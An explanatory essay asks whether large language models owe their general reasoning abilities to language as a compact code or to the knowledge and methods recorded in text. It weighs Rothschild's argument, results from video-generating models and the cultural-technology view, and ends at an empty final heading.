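# Do language models get their general abilities from language itself or from the culture recorded in text?

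## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Such models can summarise reports, write code, solve competition mathematics problems and hold a conversation on almost any subject. Cognitive scientists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about why training on text produces such a range of abilities. Some attribute it to language itself, because a system that masters a human language gains a medium that makes general reasoning possible. Others attribute it to the knowledge, methods and solved problems that many generations have recorded in language. A third view is that language has no special role, and any sequence with a rich enough structure would work. A fourth is that nobody can separate the form of a language from its content, so the question has no clear answer.

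### How a model learns from text

Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, short strings that often match a word or a piece of one. In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) says a word usually takes one to three tokens. Most developers don't publish the details of training, but the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models with their training data and code (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Five of the six use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

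At each training step, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability. Training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a model that gave 250,624 tokens equal probability would score about 12.4. The largest K2-Horizon model scored about 0.9 for much of its training, which corresponds to typically giving the right token a probability of around 40 per cent.

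Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Four of the K2-Horizon models were trained in this stage on 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. According to the K2 Team, a model gains most of its knowledge and its general command of language during pretraining.

The network is nearly always a transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 64 of them in K2-Horizon's 32-billion-weight model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list at each position with a mixture of the lists at earlier positions, in proportions that the network computes afresh for each text. The last layer converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Nothing in this design is specific to language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) note in *How Important Is Language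 for Human-Like Intelligence?* that the same architecture can classify images. The architecture alone therefore cannot explain why models that learn from text have such broad abilities, which is a reason to examine the data they learn from.

The prediction exercise rewards any knowledge that helps a model predict the next word, whether it is about language or the world. Knowing English grammar makes "are" more probable than "is" after "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet". Knowing geography helps after "The tallest mountain in the world is Mount", and knowing arithmetic helps after "3 * 7 =". All three lower the same number, the prediction error, so we can't tell from that number which kind of learning lowered it.

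### What counts as a general ability

General abilities, in this debate, are the capacity to draw reasonable inferences and solve problems across many unrelated subjects, including tasks that did not appear in training. This definition is close to Rothschild's criteria, which are that a system should regularly make reasonably good inferences over a wide range of the domains people reason about, such as causes, number and the goals of other agents, and that it should do more than repeat memorised text. For example, he asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, and it answered that the roll would move toward the low side and might fall off the edge.

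The standard concerns breadth, so a chess program that beats every human player does not meet it, while a model that makes frequent mistakes in many fields might. For Rothschild's purposes, reasonable output is enough, whether or not the model understands anything or has a mind.

The clause about unseen tasks is hard to apply. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that nobody can reasonably keep published test questions out of trillions of training tokens, and that filters that look for matching strings of words miss rephrased copies. A high test score may therefore overstate how well a model handles new tasks.

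### Three meanings of "language"

People who seem to disagree about whether language explains these abilities sometimes mean different things by the word.

In its narrowest sense, "language" means marks. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined form as any observable realisation of language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They defined meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. A model that pretrains on text receives only form, as a series of token numbers, and Bender and Koller concluded that no system could learn meaning from form alone. If language is just marks, a text-only model trivially gets everything from language. This definition is little help in separating language from culture, because the same marks carry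 both the patterns of English grammar and facts such as the boiling point of water.

Others use "language" to mean competence in a language, which covers knowing what its words are, what they mean and how they combine. Rothschild imagines a system with this competence and little else. When someone asks why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is good English and more or less on topic, but it doesn't answer the question. If such a system is possible, a system can be competent in a language without being able to reason, and something else must explain why real models do better.

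Rothschild's own case for language uses the word in a third sense, as a code for representing the world. The words "your bicycle has been stolen" take about 200 bits to store as plain text, while fifteen seconds of low-quality video of the theft would take about 12 million. The sentence leaves out the thief's coat and the colour of the lock but keeps what the owner needs to know. Crediting language in this sense is a claim about how compactly words describe situations and has little to do with grammar.

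The claim is also closer to the cultural explanation than it first appears. Lupyan and colleagues agree that language is a compact code, but they describe vocabularies as products of collective intelligence, which would make the code itself part of the cultural inheritance. They argue that very few people could invent words for exact numbers, yet we learn such words readily along with the rest of a language.

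### Formal and functional competence

Much of the debate relies on two terms from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024). Formal competence is skill at producing and recognising well-formed language. One of the paper's examples is "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", where the verb must be "are" to agree with "dogs", even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before it. Functional competence is skill at using language to do things that need knowledge, reasoning or social understanding. "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" is grammatically simple, but to say it at the right moment, a speaker has to know about age limits and draw a conclusion from them. The paper examines four areas of functional competence: formal reasoning such as logic and mathematics, knowledge of the world, keeping track of the situation in a story or conversation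 as it unfolds, and reasoning about other people.

They base the distinction on evidence that language and reasoning use separate networks in the human brain. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, find the distinction useful but object that tests of a model's thought always rely on language.

Mahowald and colleagues put the meanings of words and their combinations under formal competence, and general conceptual knowledge, which a person can also apply to a picture, under functional competence. Formal competence is therefore broader than skill with form in Bender and Koller's sense, which excludes meaning. Linguistic form means the structure of a language, which is what a model could learn about the language apart from its subject matter. This structure consists of sounds or letters, word forms, grammar and the patterns in which words occur.

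In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues judged models close to human level in the formal competence of English and patchy in functional competence. They proposed that next-word prediction is enough for a model to master formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, though they allowed that a model could in principle acquire much functional competence from language input alone. Some of their evidence, such as GPT-4's failures at arithmetic with large numbers, is now dated. The K2 Team report that their largest model, when trained only on next-token prediction, scored 92.5 per cent on the 2026 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils. That result is evidence of how much prediction can teach when the data include a lot of worked mathematics. It does not affect the distinction between formal and functional competence, which classifies skills without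 assuming how much of each a model has.

### What text carries besides language

Both competences describe what a model can do, whereas cultural content is in the data and consists of what people have recorded in text. It comes in at least four kinds. A fact is a piece of information, such as the height of Mount Everest. A concept is a category or abstraction people reason with, such as debt, slope or exact number. A procedure is a general method, such as finding the slope of a line through two points by dividing the difference in height by the difference in horizontal position. A worked solution applies a procedure to one case, such as calculating that the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has slope 6/2, or 3.

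Ruis and colleagues give a reason to keep these apart. For two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, they estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents raised or lowered the probability of the model's answers. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones (two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations). The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30 per cent in the larger. They almost never contained the answer to the mathematical questions, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Instead, influential documents for those questions often showed how to do the same type of calculation, in formulae or code. The mathematics was elementary, so the result may not extend to harder reasoning. If it does, a model uses recorded culture partly as a store of facts and partly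 as a source of methods, and the methods, rather than the facts, would help with a problem nobody has written about.

Concepts are hard to classify as language or culture because a language's vocabulary already contains so many of them. Whether we credit language or culture with the reasoning that number words make possible depends on whether we treat "seven" as part of English or as an invention that earlier people handed down. Experiments can show that the word matters, but they won't settle how to classify it.

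### Four comparisons that could separate the explanations

Ordinary pretraining supplies linguistic form, facts, concepts and methods together. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change one of them and see how the model's abilities change.

Researchers can give a model language with little content. The BabyLM competition does roughly this by asking entrants to train models on 10 or 100 million words, about the range a child might hear by the age of ten. If such a model mastered grammar but still reasoned poorly, that would be evidence against the idea that learning a language is sufficient for general abilities. It would not refute the idea, because a small body of text contains less language as well as less content, and the benefits of language might appear only with more of it.

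Another approach keeps the language fixed and varies what the text is about, for instance by comparing English textbooks with English small talk, or English written before some date with today's English. Developers already act as if content matters. The K2 Team chose its data mixture by predicted test scores and generated reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems because it considered explicit reasoning scarce in natural text. The effect of subject matter is hard to isolate, however, because textbooks and chat logs also differ in vocabulary and sentence structure.

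For Lupyan and colleagues, the most direct comparison is structure without language. It compares networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from non-linguistic data, using versions of the tasks that need no words. They predict that the non-linguistic networks would struggle with analogies, reasoning about other minds and learning a wide set of skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes a milder version, in which models train on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. If the early training improves the models, then structure alone can supply some of what they usually get from text. It would not show whether structure could supply all of it, because these models also train on text.

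The remaining comparison concerns performance beyond what the training text records. A model that solves a problem nobody had solved when its training text was written cannot have copied the solution. It may still have taken every concept and procedure from that text and combined them in a new way, so such a success is evidence against mere copying but not against the cultural explanation. New wording is much weaker evidence, because a model can produce it without discovering anything. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study in which most of the five-word sequences produced by GPT-2, a model from 2019, were absent from its training data.

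All four comparisons are easiest to interpret when a model has learned from human text alone, and current frontier models have not. After pretraining, they also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that succeed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a version in which software checks mathematical answers against known ones and runs the model's code on test cases. Strategies that a model finds this way may not appear anywhere in its training text. Pretraining text is also no longer always written by people. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion pretraining tokens are synthetic, which means that software generated them. A strong result from a model like this is weaker evidence about human writing than the same result from a smaller model trained on a known, human-written corpus.

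### Why the answer bears on human evolution

Humans have both language and cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that each generation learns from the last and adds to, so it is hard to tell what language contributed by itself. Language may have changed how individual people think, or it may have mattered mainly as a channel through which culture could accumulate. No one can ethically raise children on a language stripped of its culture, but researchers can train a model on something close to that. If a model that had learned a language and little else showed general abilities, it would be more plausible that language transformed individual thought. Abilities that appear only with a large stock of recorded knowledge would instead support the view of language as a channel for culture. Findings about models may not carry over to people, however. Lupyan and colleagues warn that models are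 exposed to orders of magnitude more language than any person is. Rothschild takes the models' success as proof that exposure to language can unlock significant cognitive abilities, but leaves open how far it did so in humans.

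## The view that language itself makes general reasoning possible

Rothschild (completed September 2024, lightly edited May 2026) makes the most direct case for language. He observes that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on natural language. He suggests that this is because language can leave out detail that doesn't matter and so describe situations compactly, which lets a network manage general inference with a realistic amount of data and computing power.

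By 2024, neural networks trained without language could recognise faces, steer cars and play Go extremely well, but each did one kind of task. General reasoning, as Rothschild uses the term, combines several domains in a single inference, as when someone works out from the number of cups on a table how many guests are still coming. He denies that these networks were narrow only because their developers wanted narrow products. Even though video games had been a major area of commercial research, game-playing systems still needed hundreds of hours of practice at each game. People need much less, presumably because they already know a lot about how objects and opponents behave.

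His claim is about existing AI systems, so a new system could overturn it. He doesn't claim that reasoning requires language. Infants and animals form expectations about causes, places and the goals of others without words.

One objection is that language models also work in a single domain, language. Rothschild replies with the imaginary system he calls a "fluent idiot", which met a question about state birds with a remark about nests. That system produces fluent English, so a model that gives sensible answers must be doing something more. This is a good reply, but it also helps supporters of the cultural explanation, who can say that the something more is the knowledge and methods in the training text.

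### How a compact code could help

In Rothschild's stolen bicycle example, the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" has 24 letters, which plain text stores in 24 × 8 = 192 bits, or 224 with the four spaces. For the video he assumes 100 kilobytes a second, a low rate for watchable footage. Fifteen seconds then take 15 × 100,000 × 8 = 12,000,000 bits, or 62,500 times as much as the sentence without spaces. Thirty seconds would take about 3 megabytes, as much as all of *War and Peace*.

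The sentence is more efficient than the video only for someone who wants to know whether the bicycle is gone; a detective would rather have the video. Rothschild argues that a speaker can choose what to include, whereas realistic footage has to show everything in front of the camera.

He gives several reasons why this should help a network to reason. The network has fewer possible continuations to choose from. A model with a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens has 250,624 candidates for the next token, while a single uncompressed video frame of 1280 by 720 pixels takes about 22 million bits, so the number of possible frames is 2 to the power of about 22 million. A compact code also lets developers fit many more relevant examples into the same amount of training. Much of the abstraction is also already done in text. A network given video of the theft has to pick out a bicycle, a lock and a person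 who doesn't own either before it can infer that the owner will be walking home, whereas the sentence supplies "bicycle" and "stolen".

The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. In a footnote, Rothschild says that the difficulty of prediction depends on how probability is distributed over the possibilities, not on how many there are. The standard measure is Claude Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible continuation x. If almost all the probability falls on a few continuations, H is small however many others there are. Nearly all possible frames are visual noise, and the next frame of a real video usually looks much like the last one, so the ratio of 62,500 doesn't measure how much harder video is to predict. The reason still holds as a point about relevance, because a lot of the uncertainty in a video concerns leaves, shadows and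 passers-by, and a network trained to predict every pixel has to deal with them whether or not they bear on the theft.

Rothschild argues that language is both compact and general. Chess notation is compact but not general. Players write "Nf3" when a knight moves to the square f3, using three characters to record something that would take a second or more to film. But the notation can't express that a player is tired or that the café is about to close, so a network could learn from it to play chess and nothing else. Video has the opposite problem, since it can show almost any visible event but can't easily leave anything out.

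He also does not think generality is enough. A large neural network can in principle approximate any well-behaved function, so it could develop its own compact and general code from video. Networks that recognise faces or drive cars form useful abstractions from raw images. But so far, he says, networks that have to develop such a code entirely by themselves have not matched the general reasoning that language models show.

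### What would refute the claim

Rothschild says a system without language would prove him wrong if it did something that required strong general reasoning. One example would be a video system, with no language model inside it and no training on language, that could systematically continue videos in a way that showed strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers. Another would be a system that learned new video games and board games about as quickly as people do.

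His paper pointed out that OpenAI's Sora, then the most impressive video generator, relied on a language model. In a note of May 2026, he says that if he were writing now, he would need to discuss reasoning models and world models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, but that they would not significantly change his argument. But video generators have improved a great deal since 2024, and some researchers now describe them as reasoners.

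### Video generators that solve puzzles

The best-known claim of this kind is about Veo 3, a Google DeepMind model that receives a starting image and a written instruction and generates an eight-second video. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, examined 18,384 videos and found that the Veo models could do many tasks they had not been trained to do. In one test, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. With ten attempts at each 5 × 5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78 per cent and its predecessor, Veo 2, 14 per cent. Veo 3 could also complete visual analogies in which an object changed colour or size, but it did worse than random guessing when the object was reflected or rotated.

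Rothschild had written that networks were "comparatively helpless" at general inference in a medium like video. That now looks too strong for short spatial problems. But Veo 3 does not meet his condition about language, because it follows written instructions and its training must therefore have connected words with images. The public service also uses a language model to rewrite each instruction, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this rewriter probably solved some of the tasks, such as a Sudoku. To check the others, they gave the starting images to a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task. The video generator therefore probably did the spatial work in those cases, though it had already learned from language.

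Researchers disagree about how far this ability extends. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, tested Veo 3 on twelve kinds of problem, with six videos for each case. The model could sometimes follow a path with few branches, but on longer routes it took wrong turns and skipped steps. When it had to fold shapes in three dimensions, the surfaces often failed to line up or passed through each other. They concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

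Results on written problems are easier to trace to a source. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's Sora-2 generate videos in which it worked through mathematics problems and spoke the answer. It got 92 per cent right on a set of competition-style problems. But among 115 text-based problems it had answered correctly, only about 14 per cent of the written solutions were completely correct, and 43 per cent were unreadable or illogical. A system that reaches the right answer through a nonsensical derivation probably got the answer from somewhere else. Tong and colleagues couldn't switch off any prompt rewriter inside Sora-2, so they tested Wan 2.5, which allows it. On primary-school word problems, the final frame showed the right answer 78.4 per cent of the time with the rewriter on and never with it off.

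Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test in *Pixel is All You Need*, giving image and video generators a picture of a card with a question and an empty answer box. When a rewriter first rewrote the instructions, the image model Qwen-Image-2.1 filled in the right answer on 86 per cent of the cards. When the researchers deleted only the answer from the rewritten instructions, its score fell to zero. Every other generator they could test in this way also dropped to about zero. The language components of four image models could answer most of the factual and arithmetic questions when used as chatbots. The systems therefore contained the knowledge, but only their language components could use it. Extra training taught the generators to copy visible words, but they still scored only 0 to 2 per cent on arithmetic and facts.

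This is what Rothschild would expect, and some engineers now build systems around the same division. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) describes a rewriter that does the reasoning about space and time and leaves the video model to render the result. But language does not account for everything such systems can do. In Tong and colleagues' tests, Sora-2 scored 40.2 per cent on puzzles that require judging points, lines and shapes by eye, against 35.1 per cent for the best of three leading models that answered in text. It also solved 13.3 per cent of the mazes, while the other three solved none. Language seems to be a poor medium for some kinds of spatial reasoning, which limits how general the code is.

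Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the claim that removing irrelevant detail makes inference easier. In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a ball rolls down a set of ramps and the model has to show which of three buckets it lands in. When they turned the plain line drawings into realistic photographs, with a billiard ball and wooden shelves, Veo 3.1's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 59.3 per cent. Adding depth with unrealistic textures made no significant difference for most models. The extra detail in the photographs helped even though it was irrelevant to the ball's path, perhaps because the photographs look more like the footage the models learned from. An abstract description makes inference easier only for a system that has learned to work with that kind of abstraction.

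### Systems with no text tokens, and systems with no language

A fairer test of Rothschild's claim would use a model that has never had a text component. Chu and colleagues trained several such models from scratch, with 7.6 million to 458 million weights. Each model takes in a picture and produces a picture, with no tokens or text encoder. On word problems that were not in the training data, a model with 130 million weights solved 78.6 per cent when it drew its working one frame at a time, and 1.2 per cent when it had to draw the answer at once.

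These models still relied on language, since they learned from pictures of written questions and correct working. The tasks are also narrow. But each character fills 8 × 16 pixels on the canvas, so even in pure black and white it takes 128 bits instead of the 8 in plain text, and the models still learned to calculate. The compression that matters therefore probably comes from describing the world in words and numbers, rather than from storing those words efficiently.

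*VideoWorld* (Ren, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Rothschild's condition. The researchers trained a model with 300 million weights on unlabelled video and reported that it played Go at the level of a 5-dan professional, without searching through possible moves or receiving rewards for winning. They also tested it on robot control. This shows that a network can learn rules and some planning from video alone. But Go is the kind of problem that Rothschild already considered tractable. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, so a position needs at most about 572 bits (361 × log₂ 3), however many pixels the video uses to show it. The result doesn't suggest that the model could learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person.

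Ren and colleagues also found that the model's representation of visual change was crucial, and they added a component to improve it. In the follow-up, *VideoWorld 2* (2026), that component compresses future changes in the image into a small set of codes. This supports Rothschild's view that compact representation makes learning easier, but it weakens the link between compact representation and language, because the network learned the code for itself. *VideoWorld 2* moves from board games to real-world video and is meant to learn without language supervision. However, it uses mainstream video generators as its framework, and these usually learn from captioned footage. If it kept their trained weights, its training indirectly included some language.

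Networks trained without language may learn to reason about single domains before they can reason generally. Garrido and colleagues reported in a 2025 paper, cited by Wiedemer and colleagues, that an understanding of intuitive physics emerges from self-supervised training on natural video, in which the footage itself provides the right answers. That goes against Rothschild's statement that no network learns intuitive physics just from videos. But it doesn't meet his test, which also requires a system to reason about agents and numbers.

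The same standard applies to interactive world simulators, which generate each new frame in response to what a user does. A simulator that kept a kitchen consistent while someone walked around it would have learned something about space. To be a counterexample to Rothschild's view, it would also have to show correctly what happens when a pan boils over and what the cook does next. If users describe the scene they want in words, the simulator has been trained on language, so its successes can't be evidence against his view.

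None of these systems reasons broadly without language, so they don't refute the claim, but they are not a very demanding test of it. The impressive video generators all learned from language, and the models that didn't are far smaller than a language model with 32 billion weights. It is unclear from these systems whether training on video without language cannot produce broad reasoning or developers have simply had little reason to try it on a large scale.

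### The code or what people have written in it

Even if Rothschild is right about every system so far, text and video differ in more than their efficiency. A sentence about a stolen bicycle exists because someone thought the theft worth reporting, and other sentences explain how to claim on the insurance or why thieves prefer cheap locks. A street camera records the theft but not what people think about it. A language model learns from language's compact code and the recorded thinking together, so we can't tell from its success which matters more. The computer scientist Sergey Levine attributes the advantage of text over video to the human reasoning that text records.

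A program could write trillions of true English sentences about the positions of coloured blocks. They would be as compact as any other English sentences, and a network could learn to predict them, but few people would expect that network to become good at law or medicine. An efficient code therefore leads to general abilities only if the text written in it contains something worth learning, and Rothschild's argument about tractability does not establish how much those abilities depend on that content.

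He comes close to accepting this. He writes that for language models, the benefit comes from exposure to large amounts of information in linguistic form, and learning a language is "not separable" from learning about the world. He adds that the same is true of children. This makes his position more plausible but also closer to the cultural explanation, especially if words are abstractions that earlier speakers worked out.

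The best reply on his behalf is that recorded knowledge is no use to a network that can't extract it. People have filmed a great deal of skilled activity, including cooking, surgery and engine repair. If only content mattered, networks should be able to learn general reasoning from that footage too, but so far they have learned only narrow skills. The form of the record must therefore matter as well. But film mostly shows what people do, and their reasons are usually in the narration, which is itself language. The reply gives good grounds to think that present training methods need an efficient, general code, but it doesn't show that a network with such a code and little recorded knowledge would reason any better than the fluent idiot.

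## The view that the abilities come from the culture recorded in text

Supporters of the cultural explanation think a model's abilities come from what people have written, not from the language they wrote it in. Over many generations, people have worked out how to treat a fever or prove a theorem and have written much of this knowledge down. A model that learns to predict their writing gains access to that knowledge.

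The best-known form of the view comes from the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that people should stop debating how intelligent a language model is and treat it as a cultural technology, a tool for passing on what other people know. They list writing, print, libraries, internet search and "even language itself" as earlier examples, so they don't treat language as an alternative to culture. Like Rothschild, they describe language as a code that compresses information, but they focus on how it lets people pass on what they have learned.

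### Transmission and truth

Yiu and colleagues base their case on a contrast between two ways of gaining knowledge. In transmission, a person takes on a belief or skill from someone else, whether or not it fits the world. In truth-seeking, a person works back from evidence to the structure of the world that produced it, and revises the answer when new evidence goes against it. Yiu and colleagues call this working back the inverse problem. Culture needs truth-seeking to produce discoveries worth imitating, and transmission so that each person doesn't have to start from nothing.

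A pupil who gives the right answer in an exam may remember the lesson or may understand the subject well enough to make new predictions, and it is often hard to tell which from behaviour. Yiu and colleagues think language models can help to separate the two, because a model learns from text and has no other contact with the world. If a model can write grammatical English, then people's writing contains enough to teach grammar, whereas an ability the model lacks may require contact with the world.

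It is safer to draw the inference from a model's success than from its failure, since a model may fail because it is too small or was trained the wrong way. Gopnik's group found that 2023 models did worse than young children at discovering new uses for objects, but much better models have appeared since.

Their definition of imitation includes reproducing the strategies behind someone's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, so a model that applied a textbook method to new numbers would still count as imitating.

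### Markets and job applications

Two years later Gopnik extended the argument with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Their *Science* paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al., 2025), compares models with markets and bureaucracies as well as libraries. The comparison draws on Friedrich Hayek's account of prices, in which a single number summarises what thousands of people know and leaves out most of the detail. A manufacturer who buys tin, for example, doesn't need to know that a mine has flooded or that a rival has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and the manufacturer uses less.

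Farrell and colleagues think a language model summarises text in a similar way, keeping the patterns that help with prediction and losing much of the rest. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They argue that the algorithms are powerful but relatively simple, and that the models succeed mainly because of the human work they depend on, from libraries and the web to the people who rate and use the systems.

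Farrell and Shalizi add in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that someone with access to a model and its training data can trace an output back to particular texts and their authors. Ruis and colleagues did this on a small scale for factual and mathematical questions.

Much of this work is about what models are, and its main conclusion is that they are not intelligent agents. Where their abilities come from is a separate question. In *Thoughts on Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that people didn't invent the languages they speak or the legal systems they live under, and that we acquire most such knowledge in a way closer to imitation than to trial and error. Nobody concludes from this that people are not agents. A model could also owe all its abilities to culture and still be an agent, so arguments about whether models are agents neither support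 nor refute the cultural explanation.

### Levine's argument from video

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a puzzle about video. Language models get a wide range of mind-like abilities from one simple training procedure, so one might infer that the brain learns in much the same way. Scientists often prefer theories that explain a lot with a little, such as Levine's example of Hooke's law, F = −kx, which predicts the motion of a spring from its stiffness k and its extension x.

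Networks that predict video have produced much less general reasoning than networks that predict text. If prediction explained the brain's intelligence, video networks should do at least as well, since video shows the physical world directly. Video is also plentiful. Midha and Song (2024), in *Beyond Language Inside a Hundred Trillion Token Video Model*, put the training data of one video generator, Luma's Dream Machine, at the equivalent of hundreds of trillions of text tokens. K2-Horizon's pretraining used 22 trillion. The Dream Machine figure exaggerates how much there is to learn, because neighbouring frames repeat one another and Song, who was Luma's chief scientist, had a product to promote. Even so, a shortage of video is unlikely to explain the difference in reasoning.

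Levine suggests that a language model learns by observing the human mind and copying its function. A camera records a scene without interpreting it, so a network that learns from the footage has to infer what the objects are and why people act as they do. Writers have already done that work, so a model that learns from text can copy some of their mental representations without discovering how people came to have them. Levine calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". His title refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside, which he compares to the traces that human thinking has left in text.

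A doctor's note might read, "Fever for three days, stiff neck, light hurts his eyes. Sent to hospital to rule out meningitis." A video of the appointment would show a man squinting and failing to lower his chin to his chest. In the note, the doctor has picked out the signs that matter and recorded what they led him or her to conclude. A model that learns to predict many such notes has to learn which signs go with which suspicions, connections that doctors have already made.

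The note is also far shorter than the video, so Rothschild's explanation fits this case just as well. The gap between text and video is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer either explanation.

A team at MIT uses Plato's cave to make a different point. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2026 that they think very different AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world. In their version of the cave, text and images are both shadows of the same world, so a language model learns about the world through text. Levine's view is compatible with some convergence, since a copy of how people think about cats is also an indirect representation of cats.

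The two readings predict different results when most writers are wrong. If nearly every text repeats a mistake about history but a few contain the evidence against it, a model that copies human thinking should repeat the mistake, while a model that has worked out what happened should be able to correct it. Next-token prediction mostly rewards repeating the mistake, which supports Levine's reading, although a model could represent the truth and still predict that writers will get it wrong.

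### Facts or methods

The cultural explanation has a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, text supplies facts, and the ability to reason with them comes from somewhere else. In the strong version, text also supplies the methods of reasoning. Rothschild could accept the weak version and still hold that language makes the reasoning possible, so only the strong version conflicts with his view.

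*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to the strong version by claiming that models "sample from the pool of collective human rationality". Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains what might be in such a pool. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who used "intelligence" for a power that belongs to one person and dies with them, and "intellect" for intelligence that people have stored in shared symbols, habits and chains of reasoning. The alphabet is Barzun's example. Inventing it took a series of intelligent acts, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn to use it.

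Shalizi thinks models have learned nearly all of our formulas, templates and stereotypes. Many of these are ways of organising thought, such as the order of methods and results in a scientific paper. People often pick them up by reading and practising, without being able to state them, so a model could learn them from examples even if no text explained them. Shalizi denies that models are reasoning systems, but that doesn't affect the strong version, which only has to explain why their answers are reasonable.

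A multiplication shows how the two versions differ. To calculate 4,739 × 58, we can split 58 into 50 and 8:

4,739 × 50 = 236,950

4,739 × 8 = 37,912

236,950 + 37,912 = 274,862

Multiplying larger numbers takes some facts, such as 9 × 8 = 72, and a method: split one number, multiply by each part and add the results. Suppose a developer removes every example and description of that method from the training text but keeps the times tables and the explanation that multiplication is repeated addition. On the weak version of the view, a model that reasons well should still be able to find the method, or at least a slower substitute, because its reasoning didn't come from the removed text. On the strong version, we should expect it to do much worse.

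We would learn less by removing a fact. If the developer deletes 7 × 8 = 56 but leaves the methods in place, a good model could recover it by adding 7 to 7 × 7 = 49, which both versions allow for.

The experiment would be hard to run because the same method appears in other contexts. For example, finding the area of an L-shaped room by dividing it into two rectangles also involves splitting a problem, multiplying and adding. If the model succeeded, a supporter of the strong version could say that it had learned the method from examples like this. The developer would have to remove those too, and might remove so much mathematics that a failure would prove little. Ruis and colleagues found evidence that models draw on documents showing similar calculations, which fits the strong version, but they estimated the documents' influence and did not retrain the models without them.

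### Can a library answer a new question?

On this view, a model's output can be new and still be a product of culture. A model can explain a tax form as a sea shanty even if no author has ever done so, whereas a library returns only what someone has put into it. Gopnik and her colleagues accept this difference. In an interview with the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik describes AI as possibly a new way of recombining accumulated knowledge as well as accessing it. Farrell and colleagues say much the same about older social technologies. For example, no trader sets the market price of tin, but the price depends entirely on what traders know and do.

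That explains why the output can be new, but not why it is so often sensible. Shalizi's answer is smoothing, a statistical technique that estimates what to expect in an unfamiliar case from similar familiar ones. In a simple form, the probability of the next word x after a context c is

p(x | c) = Σ K(c, cᵢ)[xᵢ = x] / Σ K(c, cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is a context in the training text and xᵢ is the word that followed it. K measures how similar the two contexts are, and the square bracket equals 1 if xᵢ is the word in question and 0 otherwise. For example, the training text might not contain "The vase that fell off the balcony will", but might contain the same sentence about a plate, a cat and a feather, followed by "smash", "land" and "drift" respectively. If the similarities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, "smash" gets a probability of 80 per cent. In a real model, the weights determine which contexts are treated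 as alike, without a stored list of sentences. Shalizi describes attention as a form of this smoothing.

Farrell and Shalizi give a more realistic example involving "dual circulation", a broad economic strategy of China's leaders. A model could explain in plausible detail how to apply the strategy to the manufacture of ball bearings, even if no senior official had ever written guidance on the subject. The strategy and the facts about ball bearings are both on record, and the model connects them, whereas a card catalogue could only direct an official to sources on each.

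This is a good reply to the objection that a cultural technology can't answer new questions, but it depends heavily on the measure of similarity. It is easy to see that a falling vase is like a falling plate. With a new legal dispute or an unfamiliar equation, deciding which earlier cases are relevantly similar may be most of the problem. Smoothing describes the kind of calculation the model performs, but it doesn't explain how the model came to make such good comparisons.

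The same difficulty applies to combining methods. With 1,000 recorded methods, there are 999,000 ways to use one and then a different one, and most would be useless for any given problem. A supporter of the strong version can reply that people also write down how they choose methods. Someone writing out a solution may first note that an equation looks like a quadratic, and a mechanic on a forum may explain why to check the battery before the starter motor. A model could learn from such passages when to use a method as well as how. I know of no better reply in defense of the cultural explanation, but with this reply the explanation depends on how far those choices carry over to problems unlike the recorded ones.

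### What would count against the view

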